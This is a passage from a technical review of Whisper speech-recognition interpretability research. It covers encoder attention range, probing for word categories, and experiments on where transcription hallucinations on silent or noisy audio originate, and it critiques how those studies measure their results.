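Unlike Reid's sliding window, an isolated block lets no information across its edges, however many layers the encoder has. This makes the 5-second result hard to interpret. Five seconds of audio is enough to recognise a word, so a lack of distant context probably isn't the whole problem. A block edge can also cut a word in two. When the encoder can use the first half while processing the second, as in the last row, most of the damage disappears.

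Later audio seems to help Whisper mostly when it comes soon after the sound being encoded. Zhou, Song and colleagues (*Adapting Whisper for Streaming Speech Recognition via Two-Pass Decoding*, 2025) fine-tuned Whisper medium on 5,800 hours of earnings calls, with masks that hid audio after the current chunk. The word error rate was 25.54% with chunks of 0.1 seconds, 18.35% with 0.5 seconds and 16.65% with 1.5 seconds. Most of the improvement came from lengthening the chunks to half a second, roughly the length of a word. Some of the remaining errors were in formatting, such as "1.3 million dollars" for "$1.3 million". The encoder has to reach "dollars" before the decoder can write the dollar sign.

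An encoder can work with a much narrower window if it is trained with one from the start. In *Moonshine v2*, Kudlur, King and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch in which each encoder layer reads 16 positions back (0.32 seconds) and at most four ahead (0.08 seconds). The largest version has 245 million parameters and 14 encoder layers, which together can reach about 4.5 seconds into the past. Its word error rate on clean audiobooks is 2.08%. Kudlur and colleagues think full attention helps resolve ambiguous sounds using distant words, but they didn't train an otherwise identical model with full attention, so it is unclear how much the narrow window reduces accuracy.

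These systems show that accurate transcription needs little long-range attention in the encoder. The original Whisper may use more than it needs.

### Word categories in large-v3

Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes on the encoder of large-v3 to see what it represents besides the words. The best probe for the speaker's gender, at layer 25, was 94.6% accurate. The classifier for Whisper tiny had failed to predict gender. For four accents, they report a peak accuracy of 97.0% at layer 22, but this looks doubtful because their appendix gives only 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25.

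To test whether the encoder represents meaning, they synthesized speech for 50 words in each of 11 categories, such as fruits, tools and countries. They averaged the encoder's vectors over time and trained probes to tell two categories apart, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose noticeably around layers 18 to 21 and averaged 85.6% in the last layer.

Categories can differ in sound as well as meaning. Many country names end in "-ia" or "-land", and countries were the easiest category in the appendix, at 91.2%. But academic subjects also share endings ("-ology", "-ics") and averaged only 73.0%. The late rise also counts against a simple acoustic explanation, since a probe could probably read something like word length from early layers. Invented words with the same endings would be a good control.

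The details of this experiment are unreliable. Glazer and colleagues report 66 category pairs in the main text and 47 in the appendix, but 11 categories make 55 pairs. The appendix also describes vectors of 768 numbers, which is the width of Whisper small, while those of large-v3 have 1,280. The best pairs scored 100%, 96.7% and 93.3%, which would fit a test of 30 words, since each word would be worth 3.3 points. The general rise through the layers is more believable than any single score.

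The recordings were of separate words, so even if the probes do detect meaning, the result can't show that the encoder uses the rest of a sentence to identify a word.

### "White lice" and "white rice"

In a second experiment, Glazer and colleagues synthesised 700 sentences in which one word sounds like a more plausible alternative, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the plausible word in 153 sentences, or 22%. Qwen2-Audio, which they describe as Whisper's unchanged encoder attached to a large language model, did so in 251. Since both systems use the same encoder, the extra errors must come from the parts after it.

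They then patched Whisper's components with activations from white noise:

$$\tilde{a} = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{speech}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{noise}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much noise to mix in. In 136 of the 153 cases, patches restored the word actually spoken. Encoder patches worked in 130 cases (85.0%) and decoder patches in 126 (82.4%), so both worked in at least 120. Glazer and colleagues conclude that semantic influence originates in the encoder.

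That conclusion depends on what counts as restored. They patched all the encoder and decoder components, and the large overlap suggests that a case counted if any one patch worked, though they don't state the rule. Each encoder layer has at least two components, self-attention and the MLP, so there are at least 64 attempts per sentence. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of changing the choice, about 86% of cases would count as restored after 64 attempts. Real patches aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a high total could come from patches that rarely work.

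"Lice" and "rice" sound alike, so the model may score them almost equally, and a small disturbance could switch its choice in either direction. Glazer and colleagues report no control for this, such as measuring how often the same patches turn a correct word into a wrong one. An encoder patch also changes the decoder's input, so it could overcome a bias that lies entirely in the decoder. The experiment therefore shows that changing the encoder can reverse these errors, but not that the errors start there.

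A better experiment, suggested by Reid's cutting test, would be to take the encoder's vectors for "lice" from a neutral sentence and insert them into a sentence where Whisper wrote "rice". If Whisper then wrote "lice", the context had probably altered the encoder's vectors for that word. If it still wrote "rice", the decoder would be the more likely source of the error.

### Why local attention can still carry context

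An encoder with mostly local attention could still produce both results. A spoken word usually lasts less than a second, so telling a fruit from a tool doesn't require distant audio. In "white lice", the misleading word comes right before the ambiguous one.

Information from more distant positions can travel through successive layers. With $k = 10$ in every head, a 32-layer encoder could pass information across 320 positions, or 6.4 seconds, slightly further than Whisper tiny's four layers can reach with $k = 75$. One or two long-range heads per layer would extend this range to the whole window.

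Extra layers also allow more processing. In large-v3, word categories become readable only after about 18 layers, while Whisper tiny's whole encoder has four. *BrainWhisperer* (2026), a system that turns brain recordings into text, divides its encoder in a similar way. The lower layers have a narrow attention window and predict phonemes, while the upper layers have no limit on their attention window. Whisper tiny may still represent more than phonemes. Reid mentioned simple probes on its last two layers that seemed to detect French and the presence of speech, but gave no accuracy figures.

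Reid's masking results and Glazer's probing results therefore don't contradict each other, but they come from very different models. Running the category probes on Whisper tiny and the per-head masks on an unmodified large-v3 would show whether the results differ because of model size.

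## Experiments on where hallucinations come from

If Whisper's hallucinations come from text patterns the decoder learned, they should appear when the decoder gets no useful audio, and changes to the decoder should stop them. Experiments partly confirm both predictions. But changes to the encoder can also stop hallucinations, so stopping them by changing one component is weak evidence that the component caused them.

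### The decoder without useful audio

In the padding test, Reid gave the decoder its usual start-of-transcript, language and task markers, followed by a word. The decoder's predictions followed common word pairs, so Reid concluded that the model relies on these pairs when it has no acoustic information.

This test didn't fully isolate the decoder, because cross-attention was still reading the 1,500 vectors that the encoder computes for silence. Some silence in the training data probably came with text, such as subtitle credits, so those vectors may make some words more likely. Setting the output of cross-attention to zero would have isolated the decoder better. Reid also looked only one token ahead, which doesn't show whether the decoder would go on to write a sentence or stop.

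Glazer and colleagues instead gave the decoder audio that the encoder had only partly processed, a method they call the encoder lens. They took the vectors from an intermediate encoder layer of large-v3, applied the encoder's final normalisation, and passed the result to the unchanged decoder. They used 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese.

| Encoder layer passed to the decoder | What the decoder wrote |
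|---|---|
| 0 to 22 | Mostly nothing, or a punctuation mark |
| 20 to 27 | Occasionally a grammatical phrase that starts like the speech and then departs from it |
| 27 to 30 | Increasingly, repetition loops (about 60% of samples) |
| 31 and 32 | Fluent transcripts |

In one recording the speaker begins "Yes, I need repose". The decoder produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom" from layer 26, which is what one would expect from a weak language model that gets three words from the audio and predicts the rest.

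The early layers fit that explanation less well, because the decoder wrote almost nothing when given their vectors. These vectors are of little use to the decoder, so if it filled every gap in the audio with likely text, it should have hallucinated most on them. Perhaps they are too unlike its training inputs to trigger much text. The same decoder often loops on layer 30's output but not on layer 32's, so the loops also depend on the encoder's output.

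Qwen2-Audio, which has a much larger language model as its decoder, failed differently. It output the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of the 400 recordings, whatever the language. Glazer and colleagues suspect the sentence comes from a training set of emotional speech. A memorised sentence like this is closer to Whisper's subtitle credits than to ordinary next-word prediction.

*Residual Stream Contrast* describes a more direct test of whether a transcript depended on the audio. The test runs the finished text through the decoder twice, once with the real audio and once with null audio, and measures how much the residual stream changes. Little change suggests that the text didn't depend on the audio. On a selected set of 325 examples, the score ranked a random hallucination and a random non-hallucination correctly 94.8% of the time. The signal was concentrated in a few cross-attention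 heads. But if the null audio resembles silence, the residual stream would also change little for a subtitle credit triggered by silence, so the test can't distinguish that cause from the decoder ignoring the audio.

### Switching off self-attention heads

Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, masked self-attention heads in the decoder of large-v3. They tested the model on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 city sounds lasting up to four seconds, and counted any text it produced as a hallucination. The original model produced text for 99.97% of the clips, and masking heads 1, 6 and 11 reduced this to 24.10%. The same masking raised the word error rate from 2.12% to 3.57% on clean audiobooks and from 4.07% to 5.98% on harder ones.

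Wang and colleagues say that 3 of the decoder's 20 heads account for over 75% of hallucinations. But large-v3 has 20 self-attention heads in each of its 32 decoder layers, or 640 in total. They later retrained heads 1, 6 and 11 in every layer, so each number seems to refer to 32 heads, and the mask probably removed 96. The numbering is arbitrary, so head 1 in one layer has no built-in connection with head 1 in the next. The result therefore doesn't identify three specific heads that cause hallucination.

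The heads' effects also don't simply add up. Masking heads 1 and 11 together left a higher hallucination rate than masking head 1 alone, and masking head 0 as well as the other three raised both the hallucination rate and the word error rate. Wang and colleagues also report that masking any of 12 other head numbers increased hallucination, but the original model had already produced text for all but about three clips, so the rate could hardly increase. Masking 96 heads chosen at random across the layers would be a useful control.

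Retraining the selected heads on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts worked better than masking them. The hallucination rate fell to 15.51%, with word error rates of 2.19% and 4.13%. When Wang and colleagues retrained the whole decoder the same way, the hallucination rate fell to 0.01% but the word error rate reached 100%, presumably because the model had stopped producing text.

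They also tested Conformer-CTC, a speech recogniser that doesn't use the words it has already written to predict the next one. It produced text for only 13.52% of the clips. This supports the language-model explanation. However, the two models were also trained on different data, and Whisper's weakly labelled transcripts may account for much of the gap.

### Cross-attention and repetition

Repetition seems to depend on a different part of the decoder. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 English and Japanese recordings on which large-v3 tended to loop. In each decoder layer, they either set the output of one component to zero or replaced it with activations from a clean recording (patching). Patching cross-attention in layer 23 resolved 76% of the cases, and patching it in layer 18 resolved another 13%. Patching only head 13 of layer 18 suppressed repetition by 78.1%. Changes to self-attention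 and the MLPs had no measurable effect.

The decoder reads the audio through cross-attention, so a loop may occur because the decoder fails to move forward through the recording, rather than because it relies too much on language prediction. This would help explain why turbo repeats itself far more than large-v3 but hallucinates about as often on silence. Self-attention could still play a role, since Glazer and colleagues changed one layer at a time, while Wang and colleagues apparently changed all 32 at once.

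Glazer and colleagues suggest that engineers could adjust these components without harming normal transcription, but their main paper gives no word error rates after patching. This matters because the patch replaces information about one recording with information about another, so it could break a loop without producing the right words.

Adjusting cross-attention can also reduce hallucination on non-speech audio. *AURA* (Shankar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained small adjustments to the cross-attention heads of large-v3 and added a control that can strengthen these adjustments when attention is scattered or jumps between positions. The training data was again non-speech audio with empty transcripts. The hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K fell from 89.18% to 1.94%, while word error rates rose from 1.91% to 2.29% on clean audiobooks and from 3.57% to 3.65% on harder ones.

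Shankar and colleagues also repeated Wang's approach and retrained three self-attention heads. This gave a hallucination rate of 2.10%, with word error rates of 2.10% and 3.65%. Retraining two different parts of the decoder thus gave almost the same improvement, so it is hard to argue from either result that hallucinations start in the part that was retrained.

### Removing directions from the decoder

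Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala reduced hallucination without any retraining. They compared decoder activations for non-speech clips on which Whisper wrote text with activations for clips that it correctly rejected. They subtracted the activations in pairs and used singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, to find where the pairs differed most. For large-v3 they kept four directions at decoder layer 28. They then removed the part of each activation $h$ that lay along them:

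$$\tilde{h} = h - (hB^\top)B,$$

where the rows of $B$ are the four directions. To protect real speech, they did this only when the original no-speech probability was at least 0.05.

The hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K fell from 76.08% to 2.74%, but word error rates rose from 4.06% to 6.17% on clean audiobooks and from 5.87% to 6.57% on harder ones. Applying the method to every clip lowered the hallucination rate to 0.87% but raised both word error rates to about 13%. In that setting, the software rejected more than a tenth of the speech clips as non-speech.

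Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report that the method produces those rejections by raising the no-speech probability, which pushes more clips over the 0.6 threshold at which their procedure returns an empty transcript. When they chose the directions, they used the same kind of threshold to decide which clips counted as correctly rejected, so they may mostly have found the directions that control the no-speech probability. Counting the text the decoder produces before the filter discards it would show whether the decoder also hallucinates less.

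### Signals in the encoder

Aparin and colleagues tested whether hallucination can be predicted before the decoder starts. They averaged the encoder's vectors over each non-speech clip and trained a linear classifier on the averages to predict whether Whisper would hallucinate. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random clip that triggers hallucination above a random clip that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a mixture of test sounds, the AUC averaged over layers was 0.76 for Whisper small and 0.77 for large-v3. Prediction was best in the last layers.

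These classifiers partly learned the sounds in their training data. Aparin and colleagues trained one for Whisper small on noise from MUSAN, a collection of music, speech and noise, and its AUC on a different noise collection was only 0.46. Training on a wider range of sounds helped.

Aparin and colleagues argue that hallucination is not only a decoder problem, because the encoder's representations already reflect it. But the encoder's output would have to differ between clips that cause hallucinations and clips that don't, even if the fault lay entirely in the decoder. The decoder's only information about a clip comes from the encoder, and with the greedy decoding they used, the same encoder output always gives the same text.

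They then steered the encoder using sparse autoencoder features:

$$z' = z + \alpha\, s \odot \bar{z}.$$

$z$ contains the feature activations, $\bar{z}$ contains their average values, and $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. The entries of $s$ are −1 for selected features that predict hallucination, +1 for those that predict its absence, and 0 for all other features. Steering 25 features in the last encoder layer of Whisper small, with $\alpha = 3$, cut the hallucination rate from 72.63% to 14.11%. The word error rate rose from 3.50% to 4.45% on clean audiobooks and from 10.28% to 11.34% on harder ones.

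Chinese transcription worsened much more. The character error rate rose from 21.96% to 79.01% on one test set and from 26.98% to 92.98% on another. Aparin and colleagues suspect their autoencoder had no Chinese speech in its training data. However, passing activations through the autoencoder without steering raised the two error rates only to about 30% and 36% on average across layers. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from the steering, which suggests the features also matter for recognising Chinese speech.

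For large-v3, steering ten features in each of two encoder layers reduced the hallucination rate from 86.88% to 27.33%. Word error rates rose from 2.11% to 3.70% and from 4.02% to 7.58%.

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues had already steered 100 features in Whisper small. This cut the share of non-speech clips falsely detected as speech (those with a no-speech probability below 0.5) from 37% to 11%, and raised the word error rate from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the steering strength almost eliminated the false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

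*Listen Like a Teacher* (2025) also describes a change to the encoder of Whisper small, called adaptive layer attention, followed by training in which the model learns from a teacher model. The training and test data are noisy speech, so any improvement could come from recognising faint words better. The results are therefore less informative about the text Whisper produces when the audio is silent.

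### Different definitions of hallucination

The studies of large-v3 on UrbanSound8K report very different baseline hallucination rates, even though the unmodified model and the collection of sounds are the same.

| Study | What counts as a hallucination | Rate before any change |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Any text | 99.97% |
| Shankar and colleagues | Any text | 98.00% |
| Aparin and colleagues | No-speech probability below 0.6, or average log-probability above −1 | 95.98% |
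| Shankar and colleagues | Text left after standardising the transcript | 89.18% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Text left after the no-speech filter | 76.08% |

The two rates from Shankar and colleagues come from the same transcripts, but one is nearly nine percentage points lower because it doesn't count punctuation alone. Because what counts can change a rate this much, a drop to 2.74% in one study and to 24.10% in another can't show which method works better.

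The "any text" definition also counts harmless and serious errors equally. Wang and colleagues found that large-v3 transcribed 55.2% of the clips as "so", while only 8.5% of the hallucinations were longer than five tokens. A "so" is much less likely to mislead a reader than an invented sentence. Retraining the model also reduced the number of longer hallucinations, from 742 to 91.

The definition used by Aparin and colleagues has the opposite problem, because it doesn't take the text's content into account. A steered model could write the same sentence as it did before steering and no longer count as hallucinating if the no-speech probability was high enough and the text's average log-probability low enough. Whisper's own software would discard that sentence, but production software without the filter would still output it.

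### Rejecting a clip or guessing less

The decoder may contain the information it needs to reject these clips. Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes on its residual stream to distinguish 400 speech recordings from 400 non-speech recordings, focusing on non-speech clips that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. The probes were 100% accurate in layers 10 to 28. Whisper had still produced text for the non-speech clips, which suggests that the decoder detects the absence of speech but fails to use that information.

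However, the probes read the activations at the final token, after the decoder had written the transcript. They could have distinguished "thank you" from a sentence in an audiobook from the text alone. A probe at the first position, before the decoder has written any text, would better test what information the decoder could have used to output nothing.

Another of their probes predicted with 93.4% accuracy whether an audiobook transcript was error-free or among the 200 with the highest word error rates. Since large-v3 makes few mistakes on clean audiobooks, many of those 200 probably contained misheard words rather than hallucinations.

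If the information is available, many different changes could help the model use it. Edits to decoder self-attention, cross-attention, the decoder's residual stream and the encoder have all reduced hallucination. An edit to one component can reduce hallucination even if the fault is in another.

Learning when to write nothing can also look like a general improvement in transcription. Shankar and colleagues tested large-v3 on TED talks in which 21% of the segments had no words in the correct transcript. Ordinary retraining reduced the word error rate from 12.4% to 8.2% across all segments, but only from 3.8% to 3.4% on the segments with speech.

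Some models learn to produce less text whether or not anyone is speaking. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of turbo whose training data included non-speech audio. It produced words for 9.3% of clips without a voice, compared with 80.7% for the original turbo. But it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 68.0% for the original, and produced nothing for 58.0% of the clips of repeated speech.

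Zolkepli then retrained large-v3 in 33 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used non-speech audio and ordinary speech, but one also used 22,845 clips of synthetic voices saying phrases that Whisper often hallucinates. In 31 pairs, the model trained with these clips wrote words for a smaller share of real voice-free recordings, and in 32 it was better at recognizing the phrases when they were spoken.

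This result fits poorly with the simplest version of the language-model explanation. The extra clips gave the decoder more practice in writing the phrases it hallucinates, which should have made it more likely to write them when the audio contained no speech. Yet the model usually wrote less on voice-free audio, even though it had seen fewer silent examples in the same number of training steps. It had probably learned to connect the phrases more closely with their sounds. In the two exceptions, the model trained without the spoken phrases already wrote unusually little. Those two models wrote words on only 15.0% and 7.1% of the voice-free recordings, but they recovered only 51.1% and 29.2% of the phrases that were actually spoken.
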